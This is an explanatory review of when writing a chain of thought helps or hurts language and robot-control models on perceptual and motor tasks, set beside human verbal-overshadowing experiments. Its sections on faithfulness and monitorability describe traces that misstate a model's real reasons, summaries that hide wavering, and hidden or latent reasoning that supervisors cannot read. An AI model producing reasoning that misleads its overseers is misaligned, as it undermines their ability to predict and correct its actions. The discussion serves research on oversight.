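# When Putting a Nonverbal Task into Words Helps or Hurts a Language Model

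## What counts as putting a nonverbal task into words?

A language model is a program that continues text. Many now also accept pictures, and some control robots or cars, so people use them for nonverbal tasks, whose input or output is not naturally language, such as recognising a face, judging depth, drawing or moving an arm. Developers often have the model write something before it answers or acts, usually step-by-step text called a chain of thought (CoT). In direct answering, the model gives its answer or action with no text before it. Research on people suggests that writing first may do harm, because describing a face can make a person worse at recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

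A robot arm is in front of two cups, a red one on the left of the camera image and a blue one on the right. Someone tells it to lift the left cup. The software could move the arm at once, or first write a sentence about the cups. Whether that sentence helps depends on how the software works.

### From pictures to words and movements

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Everything the model writes therefore becomes input for later steps. If it writes "the red cup is on the left", that sentence enters the next computation in the same way as the user's instruction.

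*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why writing out intermediate steps can add ability. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token, which the model takes as input on the next step. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. This means a model needs to write on some tasks, while on others it tends to write but could manage without it. Picking the left of two cups probably doesn't require writing, since it takes hardly any serial steps. The same is true of many perceptual judgements, so the working-memory argument gives little reason to expect writing to improve them. It gives more reason to expect a gain in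 planning a route with twenty turns, which takes many dependent steps.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Typically, an encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers in the format the language model uses for tokens. These lists sit in the input beside the words, and the model can use them when processing every later token, including the ones it writes.

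A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot or vehicle movements. Most VLAs consist of a vision-language model (VLM) with an added output for actions, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two designs for that output. In the well-known VLAs RT-2 and OpenVLA, a tokenizer sorts each movement value into bins, and the model predicts the bins as if they were words. According to *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a burst of T time steps with D values per step takes T × D tokens under simple binning, so ten steps of a seven-value arm would take 70 tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, and software then converts the tokens back into motion. More recent VLAs, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), mostly generate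 continuous values instead, starting from random noise and refining it into a movement. In π0, which *Physical AI* (2026) treats as the reference design, a smaller network called the action expert does this using the VLM's internal states. In both designs the movement itself is not language, even when the model outputs it as tokens. Text about the scene and the plan that a VLA writes before it moves is called embodied chain of thought.

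### Describing, planning and explaining

The arm's model might write a description, a plan, or an explanation. A description covers the input: "There are two cups, and the red one is on the left." It can be false, and even a true description leaves things out, such as the angle of the handle or how full the cup is. A plan covers the output: "Reach for the red cup, close the gripper, lift." It can be wrong even when the description is true, for example if the model correctly writes that the red cup is on the left but then proposes to lift the blue one. An explanation comes after the arm has moved: "I took the red cup because it was on the left." It can't affect the movement it explains, but it may affect the next one if it stays in the model's input.

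Real traces mix these. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving model that writes a scene description, then a justification for the move, then a short command such as "lane keeping" or "turn right", and finally a trajectory. Text that comes early doesn't necessarily influence what the model does. The model's internal states may already favour one cup before it writes the first word, in which case a sentence that looks like a plan is really an explanation that comes first.

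A reasoning trace is the written text of one chain of thought. The written relation is the spatial claim in that trace, here "the red cup is on the left".

### Two routes to the cup

Foutter and colleagues write a policy, meaning a rule that maps observations to actions, as a product of two probabilities:

p(action, text | observation) = p(text | observation) × p(action | text, observation)

For the arm, the observation is the camera image together with the instruction. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes a particular text given that observation. The second is the probability of a particular movement given both the text and the observation. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any system that writes and then acts. It is useful here because the observation appears in both factors, so the image can affect the movement directly as well as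 through the text.

How much the model's output depends on the text, and how much it depends directly on the image, has to be measured. At one extreme the text has no effect on the output, and at the other the image has no further effect once the text is fixed. A robot arm cannot quite reach the second extreme, because "lift the red cup" does not give the exact point at which to close the gripper. The sentence may determine which cup to lift, but the image is still needed to guide the grasp. A yes-or-no question about a picture depends less on the image once the text is fixed, since one sentence can determine the whole answer.

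Some invented numbers show how writing could help or hurt. Suppose the arm lifts the correct cup 95% of the time when it acts directly. When it writes a sentence first, it names the correct cup 90% of the time. It then lifts the correct cup in 99% of trials after a true sentence, but in only 3% after a false one. Its overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.03, or 89.4%, more than five points lower than when it acts directly. If it could use the image to lift the correct cup in 60% of the trials with false sentences, the rate would rise to 95.1%, about the same as acting directly. If instead 99% of the sentences were true, the rate would be 98%, even if the arm still succeeded after only 3% of false ones.

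Someone who describes a face and tries to pick it out later has only a memory to go on. The arm's model still has the cups in its input, so in principle it could ignore a bad sentence and do no worse than before. Yet step-by-step writing often makes vision-language models less accurate on spatial questions, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*. Zhang considers three possible causes. The extra tokens or changed format might shift the answer whatever the text says, the prose might weaken the model's access to the image, or the meaning of the text might alter the decision.

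### Comparisons that isolate the words

The basic comparison is between writing before answering and answering directly, with the same images and instructions. It measures the net effect of writing but cannot separate the three causes. Zhang made the two conditions as alike as possible by appending "Answer: (" either right after the question or after the model's text, then checking which option letter had the higher probability.

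To control for length, the experimenter replaces the model's text with filler, which is neutral prose of the same length that makes no claim about the cups. If success falls as far as it does with the real text, the meaning of the real text did not cause the drop. Text placed just before the answer, including filler, can also shift a model's preference for one option letter over another, so Zhang also ran a version that ended the model's turn before requesting the answer.

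Editing the text tests whether it affects what the model does. The experimenter keeps the image the same but changes "the red cup is on the left" to "the blue cup is on the left". If the robot arm then lifts the blue cup, it has acted on the sentence. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar test for traces in general: if changes to the text rarely change the output, the text may be only for show. A later sentence that still reads "so I will lift the red cup" can cancel the edit's effect, so the result may differ if the experimenter has the model rewrite everything after the edit.

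Swapping the image tests the direct route. The experimenter keeps the text fixed and replaces the picture with one that has the opposite correct answer, here a picture with the cups exchanged. The image effect is how far the answer changes, in percentage points. For the arm, it is the chance of lifting the red cup with the original picture minus the chance with the swapped one. An arm that follows the picture lifts the red cup and then the blue one, for an image effect of 100. An arm that lifts the red cup both times scores 0, even though the red cup is now on the right.

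An effect near zero indicates text lock-in, where the answer follows the written text and no longer responds to the image. The opposite is re-grounding, where the model checks the image again when it answers, after completing the text. The text has to stay fixed for this test to work. If the model started fresh with the swapped picture, it would write that the blue cup is on the left and then lift the blue cup. The image would have acted through the sentence, so the test would not isolate its direct effect on the answer. The experimenter also needs to measure the image effect under direct answering, because a model that could never tell left from right would score near zero with or without text.

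Zhang points out that a coherent reasoner should follow its own text, so a match between text and action is not always a fault. The swap also tests whether the image can still affect the action when the text contradicts it.

### Useful, faithful and monitorable traces

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional when it improves performance, and faithful when the trace reflects the process that produced the action. A third property, monitorability, is how well someone who reads the trace can predict or detect what the model does. People easily confuse these properties because one sentence can have all three. For example, a robot arm might write that the red cup is on the left, lift the cup for that reason, and succeed more often than it would without writing, while a supervisor who reads the sentence can predict what the arm will do.

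Suppose instead that writing raises the arm's success rate from 85% to 92%, but swapping the colour names in the text never changes which cup it lifts. The reasoning is then functional but, on this evidence, not faithful. The gain might come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, in which case filler should produce it too.

A faithful trace can also be useless. Suppose the model misjudges the picture, writes that the blue cup is on the left, and lifts the blue cup because it wrote that. The trace shows exactly why the model acted, but the action is wrong. A supervisor would need to see the table to catch the mistake, since nothing in the sentence looks odd.

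A robot arm might be trained on demonstrations in which the red cup was nearly always on the left, and learn to pick red cups wherever they stand. If it writes "the red cup is on the left, so I will lift it," a reader can predict the movement correctly but will be wrong about the reason. The mistake may not become apparent until someone puts the red cup on the right.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter tests. For a step to be faithful, the model's internal activity must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. For a behaviour to be monitorable, a given monitor must detect it better than a baseline does on cases held back from development. The baseline matters because if the arm lifts the red cup in nine trials out of ten, a monitor can score 90% by always predicting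 red.

Their experiments on text tasks show that these properties do not always occur together. In one experiment, on security flaws in code, they altered a direction in a model's internal activity linked to a stated reasoning step. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the step influenced the verdict. Yet a jury of language models that had the code, the trace, the answer and even the reference solution gave exactly the right grade to only 42% of the analyses. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right for 53%.

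Even a trace that the model needs may mislead its reader. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, points out that a necessary trace can still set out the wrong derivation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) considers legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the output needed. If the arm's model wrote only "target 212, 148", the coverage might be complete, but someone without the picture could not tell which cup this referred to.

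### Hidden reasoning behind a "direct" answer

All of this depends on being able to stop a model from writing and to read what it does write, and experimenters can't count on either with recent commercial models. Even Zhang's "direct" requests to such models, with reasoning effort set high, produced hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the question set. When that happens, a comparison with visible chain of thought is between hidden reasoning alone and hidden reasoning plus visible text.

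According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning first at medium effort and above. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a request for no reasoning, and Google Cloud lists Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models whose reasoning is always on.

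The hidden text is also hard to read. OpenAI's interface gives the number of reasoning tokens but withholds their text. Anthropic returns either an empty field or a summary written by a different model. Li and colleagues treat summaries and raw traces as separate evidence, because summarising can remove hesitation and changes of course, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A supervisor who reads a summary about the red cup may never learn that the raw trace went back and forth between it and the alternative.

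Hidden reasoning of this kind is still text that someone could in principle read. Latent reasoning is intermediate computation carried in numerical states, so it leaves no text to read, edit or summarise. Every model does some latent reasoning within a single step. Korbak and colleagues warn that newer designs might do much more of it, and might then not need to put their reasoning into words.

A clean test of direct answering therefore requires a model whose reasoning the experimenter can turn off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually allow this, and they also let the experimenter insert filler and inspect internal states. A few commercial services come close to allowing it. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max produced no reasoning tokens at the lowest setting, but Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting still reasoned on 22.8% of one set of questions.

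## When does talking help or hurt people's nonverbal skills?

People in psychology experiments may also be talking to themselves silently when they write nothing, so psychologists usually give the comparison group something else to write.

### The bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a man robbing a bank. In their first study, the viewers spent the next 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber while the other half listed US states and their capitals, and afterward everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 chose correctly (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 who had listed capitals (64%). In a fourth study, the description came right after the video, and a 10-minute task separated it from the line-up.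 This time, 18 of the 37 people who had described the robber chose correctly (49%), compared with 27 of the 38 who had not (71%).

The harm seemed specific to putting a visual memory into words. Picturing the face again did no harm, and going over spoken statements in words slightly improved memory for them.

But groups of about 40 people are too small to measure the size of an effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the fourth study ran from a loss of under 1 percentage point to a loss of 44. Later experiments found an average loss of about 12 points, though some found none. The published studies also had more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that nonsignificant results went unpublished.

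Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, reran the experiment in 31 laboratories to measure the size of the effect. They used the original video and line-up and followed a preregistered plan. They meant to copy the first study, but their protocol accidentally put the description straight after the video and the 20-minute task (now a crossword) between the description and the line-up. One laboratory noticed the mistake, and 22 of the laboratories then ran a second round in the intended order.

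The mistake was useful because it allowed a comparison of two timings. In the first round, people who described the robber straight after the video were 4.0 points less accurate than people who had listed countries and capitals (95% interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory's result was distinguishable from zero in that round, so counting successes and failures would have suggested there was no effect. When people described the robber 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, the loss was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found one.

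Swapping the two tasks changes both the wait before describing and the wait between describing and the line-up. In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues varied the first wait in online experiments with 4,501 and 3,174 American adults. Describing the robber 5 or 10 minutes after the video did not measurably reduce accuracy in the line-up, but doing so after 14, 15 or 20 minutes reduced it by between 6 and 8 points. The drop was about the same at 14 minutes, when the line-up followed immediately, as at 15 minutes, when participants did another five minutes of puzzles first. This suggests that the wait before describing is what matters.

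Protzko and colleagues go further and claim that the loss jumps suddenly between 12 and 14 minutes. This claim is shakier because each estimate has a standard error of about three points, so a gradual rise could easily produce the losses at 11 and 14 minutes (3.1 and 8.0). Their task was also much harder than the laboratory version. Only about 30% of those who listed capitals found the robber, compared with 54% in the laboratories' second round. In pilot tests, the effect did not appear among people using phones and tablets.

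### Wine, grammars and golf

People recognise faces very well but find them hard to describe. If the harm comes from that gap, it should depend on how someone's skill at perceiving a thing compares with their skill at talking about it. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested this with red wine and 107 adults. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training, and the 25 experts were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars. On a four-point quiz of wine knowledge, the groups averaged 1.1, 1.9 and 3.8.

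Each person tasted a wine, spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword, then tasted four wines and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average for the other three. Describing the wine significantly lowered the intermediates' scores but made practically no difference to the experts'. Novices tended to score higher after describing it, though the gain fell just short of significance. Without describing the wine, the intermediates recognised it about as well as the experts did, but they lacked the experts' vocabulary.

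The harm disappeared on a second trial with new wines, as it has in experiments with faces and music. The intermediates who described the wines improved by 2.8 points on a scale with a maximum of 6, although their descriptions had not noticeably changed. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people may learn to switch between the words and the taste.

Researchers had not assigned these drinkers their levels of expertise, so something else about the drinkers might explain the result. Melcher and Schooler later trained people to recognise mushrooms, in a study discussed in Chin and Schooler's (2008) review, *Why do words hurt?* Describing a mushroom hurt recognition among people who had received perceptual training and helped it among those who had learned concepts for telling mushrooms apart.

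People find some of what they know hard to describe. In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. Afterwards they can tell fairly well whether new strings follow the rules, even though they can't state them. Fallshore and Schooler (1993) found in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* that putting the studied material into words made people worse at applying what they had learned to new material.

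Motor skills show a similar pattern. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance*, had golfers practise an unfamiliar putt until they could make it reliably, then either describe in detail what they had done or do an unrelated verbal task. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as the others to make the putt reliably again. The less skilled golfers showed no such loss.

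The review by Chin and Schooler extends the list to thinking that doesn't involve perception. People who talked through their reasoning solved fewer insight problems, which usually need a sudden change of approach, but talking did not hurt them on analytic problems. In another experiment, people who listed their reasons for liking or disliking strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who simply tasted. This is weaker evidence, since an amateur who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

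### Three explanations

The original explanation is that someone who describes a face as "thin nose, short dark hair" later relies on the content of that description, including its errors and omissions, instead of the visual memory. Two experiments support this. In one, forcing people to fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary, produced the strongest overshadowing. In the other, people who gave more elaborate descriptions included more wrong details, and those with more wrong details did worse at the line-up.

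The visual memory probably survives being described. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, argue that the visual memory and the description both remain and compete, so people can recover the original under the right conditions. They cite an experiment in the 1990 paper in which limiting recognition time reduced the harm, as if the picture came to mind before the words.

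The content explanation is less able to account for impaired memory of things that people didn't describe. In one experiment, people saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either made them worse at recognising both. In another, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they recognised the first 12 less well too. Describing a car has even impaired memory for a face. Many studies have also found no link between how good a description was and whether its writer recognised the face.

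These results led Schooler and others to propose that describing something changes how people process what they see next. People recognise a face largely as a whole, from the arrangement of its parts, but they describe it feature by feature, and they may continue to process faces that way in the line-up. In *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift*, Schooler (2002) adds that nonverbal activities can reverse the harm. The most direct support for this proposal comes from an experiment in which people watched the robbery video and then, instead of describing the robber, looked at large letters built from small ones, such as an S made of Js. Those who named the small letters then identified the robber less often than a control group, and those who named the large letters did so more often.

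If a temporary shift fully explained the harm, a longer delay between the description and the line-up should greatly reduce it. Some earlier studies found that a delay reduced the harm, but Protzko and colleagues saw no sign of this in their comparison at 14 and 15 minutes. A temporary shift also doesn't obviously explain why describing the robber is harmful at 15 minutes but not at 5. Chin and Schooler reported in 2008 that hardly anyone had tried to measure the shift itself, for example by testing whether describing a face makes people more likely to notice the small letters.

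A third possibility, proposed by Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), is that people remember the robber just as well after describing him but become more reluctant to choose anyone. Struggling to describe a face might make them doubt their memory, and the line-up lets them answer "not present". Clare and Lewandowsky found that people who had described the culprit did better when he was absent from the line-up, because they made fewer false identifications. When the researchers removed the "not present" option, describing the culprit no longer hurt people's performance.

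The replication provides a good test, because its report lists every laboratory's counts. Adding up the 22 laboratories of the second round gives the following:

| | Chose the robber | Chose someone else | Answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the robber (1,029 people) | 38.3% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Listed capitals (1,026 people) | 54.5% | 24.9% | 20.7% |

Describers gave many more "not present" answers, as Clare and Lewandowsky would expect. Greater caution should also have reduced wrong choices, but those stayed at a quarter. Among people who chose somebody, 61% of the describers picked the robber, compared with 69% of the others. So reluctance to choose seems to account for much of the loss, and damage to recognition for some of it. Protzko and colleagues got less consistent results from a similar analysis. Leaving out the "not present" answers removed the whole loss at 20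 minutes but almost none of it at 15.

Reluctance also doesn't explain the wine results, because the tasters had to rate every wine. If describing the wines had merely lowered all their ratings, the score would hardly have changed, because it is a difference between ratings. Other researchers have found overshadowing of faces in line-ups that required a choice.

Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems right. The results for undescribed faces are strong evidence that the content of a description is not the only cause, and the "not present" answers show that people can score lower at a line-up without having a poorer memory of the face.

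### When words help

In most of these experiments, people produce a long description of something they can no longer see. Short words can help when people have them available while they look. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. Winawer and colleagues (2007), in *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination*, showed people three blue squares at once and asked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers answered faster when the two lower squares fell on opposite sides of the word boundary, and English speakers did not. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse digits silently, a result Xie and Alanwar (2026) also stress in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. It remained when they did a spatial task at the same time instead, so they were apparently using the words as they looked.

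Hearing a name can affect whether someone sees an object at all. Lupyan and Ward (2013), in *Language Can Boost Otherwise Unseen Objects into Visual Awareness*, showed a picture to one eye while flashing patterns in front of the other, which tends to keep the picture out of awareness. People then reported whether they had seen anything. They detected the object better after hearing its name than after an uninformative sound, and worse after hearing the wrong name. The score measured sensitivity, so a greater willingness to say "yes" does not explain the gain. Both effects matter equally here, since a model that writes its own description may use the right name or the wrong one.

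Explaining examples can help people find a pattern they might miss when describing them. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Williams and Lombrozo had people study pictures of eight robots from two categories. Body shape matched the category for six of the robots, while a less obvious difference in the feet matched it for all eight. People who explained why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots. In further experiments, explaining also led to more discovery than thinking aloud or studying freely. Asking why apparently leads people to look for a pattern that covers every case.

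Looking for a broad pattern hurts learning when no reliable pattern exists. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) gave people categories whose apparent patterns had exceptions. Those who explained learned the categories less well because they kept looking for a broad rule when they needed to learn the individual cases.

Whether words help or hurt movement depends a lot on what they direct attention to. Wulf, Höß and Prinz (1998), in *Instructions for Motor Learning*, taught people to make slalom movements on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels. Some learners were told to push with the outer foot, and others to push on the outer wheels, which were directly under their feet. Those told to focus on the wheels did better in a later test than those told to focus on their feet or given neither instruction. The skilled golfers, by contrast, had to describe their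 own movements in detail.

### If the stimulus stays in view

The three explanations lead to different expectations about when writing will harm a system that can still use the picture. The example here is the robot arm from the previous section, which is choosing between a red and a blue cup.

If the content of the text causes the arm's failures, they should come mainly after false or misleading sentences. Changing a false sentence to a true one should restore the arm's performance. A second look at the cups should too, if the system gives the picture more weight than its own text. Writing about a different scene should make no difference. A correct name might even help, as it did for people trying to detect hidden objects.

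If describing a scene shifts how the system processes it, even an accurate description would do harm. After listing each cup's colour, handle and position, the system would keep treating the scene as a list of parts and do worse on anything that depends on the overall arrangement. Describing a different picture beforehand should cause the same trouble. A second look would not help much if the system still looked feature by feature, though an unrelated task in between might. Testing whether an accurate description still does harm would be a better way to separate this explanation from the previous one than using neutral filler, which would not distinguish them. Protzko and colleagues found that people who listed capitals, which is also a verbal task, recognised the robber as often as people who had only solved puzzles.

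If writing first makes the system more reluctant to choose, it would answer "neither" or "cannot tell" more often. The loss should disappear when the system has to pick one of the two cups, and writing first should improve its results when the target cup is not on the table.

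## Do models fail on the same tasks as people?

Chain of thought helps language models most with mathematics and symbolic problems. It makes them worse at some other tasks, and researchers had no good way of predicting which. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six kinds of task on which thinking in words makes people do worse. They adapted one experiment of each kind and gave it to models with and without chain of thought. Chain of thought clearly hurt performance on three of the tasks. On the other three, it helped some models and hurt others. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the idea of using human failures to predict model failures still matters.

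To get direct answers, the researchers cut off the model's output after 10 tokens, which left no room to reason. With chain of thought the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, or 8,000 in the longest task.

### Grammars, faces and vehicles

In the artificial grammar task, the model saw 15 example strings and judged whether a new one followed the same rules. The rules came from a finite-state grammar, a small network of nodes joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to the end spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars like the one Fallshore and Schooler had used with people. For each grammar, they tested the model on 44 strings, half of them valid and half made invalid by changing one letter.

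OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 87.5% of the strings correctly when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain of thought. Guessing would score 50%. In one failed trace, it wrote that all 15 example strings had seven letters, though nine had five or six, and then rejected a valid string for having only six. Chain of thought also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, except the simplest, where GPT-4o made no mistakes with either method. Telling it to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which are a good guide to these grammars, raised its accuracy with chain of thought only to 68.4%.

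In the face task, a VLM saw one face and had to pick the same person out of five candidates. An image generator produced the faces for all 500 problems. Within a problem, every face matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so an ordinary description could not single one out. All six VLMs did worse with chain of thought, though one model's two-point drop could easily be chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. In one trace, it chose the wrong person because the ear shape and hairstyle looked the same, although hair was a poor clue because all the candidates had the same kind.

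The vehicle task came from Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's work on categories with exceptions. The model saw ten vehicles one at a time, put each in class A or class B, and was then shown the right answer. It went through the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles", indicated the right class for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate. Because the correct answers from earlier passes stayed in the model's input, from the second pass onward it could get all ten right by finding each plate there and repeating the answer that followed it.

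GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a list when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. The second figure is probably too low, since lists it never learned counted as 15. With chain of thought, its accuracy stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is what the simple rule would give. Chain of thought did better than direct answering only on the first pass, when the model had no earlier answers to look up. When the researchers told the model to focus on the plate and check whether it had seen the same one before, it learned every list by the second pass, with or without chain of thought. The reasoning text had done harm by steering the model towards the wrong feature, and a better instruction fixed that. The instruction about letter pairs helped much less with the grammars.

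The table gives the results for the four best-known models, with direct answering first and chain of thought second.

| | Grammars (chance 50%) | Faces (chance 20%) | Passes to learn ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
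| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

### Logic, water and apartments

People become worse at spotting a contradiction after they explain how both statements could be true. The models received a statement of the form "If A, then it is always the case that B", followed by either "A, but it is not the case that B", which contradicts it, or just "It is not the case that B", which does not. On one set of sentences, GPT-4o scored 53.2% when it answered directly, which is close to chance, and 93.9% with chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to training. The people in the original experiment had never studied logic, while the models' training data contained a great deal of it, and the extra tokens let the models apply it.

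Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, however, lost 4 to 8 points with chain of thought on two of the three sets of sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may mirror the human effect, since these two did best when answering directly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3 Opus when answering directly, and chain of thought still improved its score slightly.

In the water task, the model saw a partly filled glass and an empty one, often of a different shape. It had to choose one of four marked fill levels for the empty glass so that the water would reach both rims at the same tilt. People do this better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. The five VLMs scored between 35% and 42% when answering directly and between 31% and 40% with chain of thought, and none of the differences was statistically significant. According to Liu and colleagues, models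 have no experience of movement, so they have no motor intuition that reasoning in words could displace. That is plausible, but with only 100 problems, a loss as large as GPT-4o's on faces could have gone undetected.

The original apartment experiment showed people 48 statements, each for four seconds, about four apartments. People who deliberated before choosing chose worse than those who did something else before choosing. The models had 80 statements about each apartment, and most of them chose better with chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly ahead. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20% on the same problems, largely because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute the general gain to memory, since people forget the statements and a model still has them in its input.

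The prompt also told the models how much the tenant liked or disliked each feature, so finding the best apartment mostly meant adding up numbers, which chain of thought is good for. Liu and colleagues accept that the changes they made in adapting the tasks may have removed the harm, and that a system that had to rely on limited memory might do worse after deliberating, as people do.

### What the human results predict

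When thinking in words makes people worse at a task, it should make a model worse only if the model shares the cause. Liu and colleagues argue that words are poorly suited to fine visual detail and irregular patterns, for people and models alike. Short memory and a lack of training in logic, by contrast, are limits of the people in those experiments. In their tables, models did worse with chain of thought in 17 of 18 comparisons on grammars, faces and vehicles, but in only 13 of 32 on logic, water and apartments. So predicting when chain of thought will hurt a model depends mostly on judging which limits it shares with people. That judgement would be more convincing if someone used it to predict results on new tasks.

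Liu and colleagues tested whether their method finds more failures than ordinary benchmarks do. They took 378 comparisons of direct answering and chain of thought from a survey by other researchers and drew 100,000 random samples of 50. No sample had as large an average loss from chain of thought as their own 50 comparisons, and only 11 samples had as many losses. The psychology literature is evidently a good place to find tasks on which chain of thought does harm.

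The test can't show why, because the earlier comparisons came from benchmarks for mathematics, common sense and other kinds of reasoning, where one would expect writing out the reasoning to help. The 50 new comparisons also came from only six tasks, so they are far from independent. A better control would use grammar-like and perceptual tasks on which thinking does not harm people. If chain of thought hurt models as much on those tasks, the human results would add little to the observation that it suits some kinds of task better than others. Liu and colleagues do not claim that people and models work in the same way.

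The paper's most quoted figure, a loss of 36.3 points on grammars, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two models that differ in their training as well as in whether they reason first. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers could not turn off, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered them directly. In a separate experiment on 440 questions, apparently the same ones, GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it used chain of thought. Most of the gap therefore remains when the model is the same. But those questions came from only ten grammars, so the loss of 23.1 points across all 100 grammars is a better estimate.

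Several of the weaker models started with scores too low to fall much. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53.5% to 51.5% on grammars, both barely distinguishable from guessing. On faces, the open-weight model InternVL2 26B fell from 9.2% to 6.0%, both well below the 20% expected by chance. The weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they recognise faces.

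The artificial faces cause a different problem. The generator made both pictures of the right person side by side, then made the four wrong candidates by altering one of those pictures. Liu and colleagues checked by eye that the right pair looked like one person and the others did not, but the right pair may still have shared quirks of lighting or rendering unrelated to identity. A model answering directly could have used those quirks. The models also had access to every face while answering, unlike the people in the bank robber experiments, so the result is about matching pictures and only loosely about memory for faces.

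### Is the cause the same?

The explanations for why words hurt people don't fit two of the follow-up experiments well. In one, the candidates in the face task no longer shared a description, so they could differ in hair colour, age or race. If words do harm because they can't capture the differences between faces, the loss should have been smaller here. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% on 100 problems, more than twice its loss on the harder faces. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is general. It also suggests that something other than a lack of suitable words was hurting GPT-4o.

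In the other, the researchers replaced the licence plates with a "plate type" of 0 or 1 that always matched the vehicle's class. This gave the list a simple rule with no exceptions, the kind that explaining helped people find in Williams and Lombrozo's experiment. When answering directly, GPT-4o learned the list in 1.84 passes on average. With chain of thought, it failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

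The way Transformers learn from examples may be part of the answer. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that show a few inputs with their outputs and ask for the output for a new input. Direct answering beat chain of thought by 5.1 percentage points on average. The rules behind these problems can be put into words, so the harm isn't limited to patterns that are hard to describe.

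Zheng and colleagues then had models write filler before answering, such as lines from Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, which suggests that putting text between the examples and the answer is itself harmful. When they moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy rose but stayed below that of direct answering. Distance is only part of the cause, because on two of the data sets real reasoning lowered accuracy more than filler that was longer. The models were also bad at stating the rules. On one data set they answered 16.7% of questions correctly with chain of thought but could both state and apply the rule in only 5.3% of cases, so they must sometimes have reached the right answer despite what they wrote.

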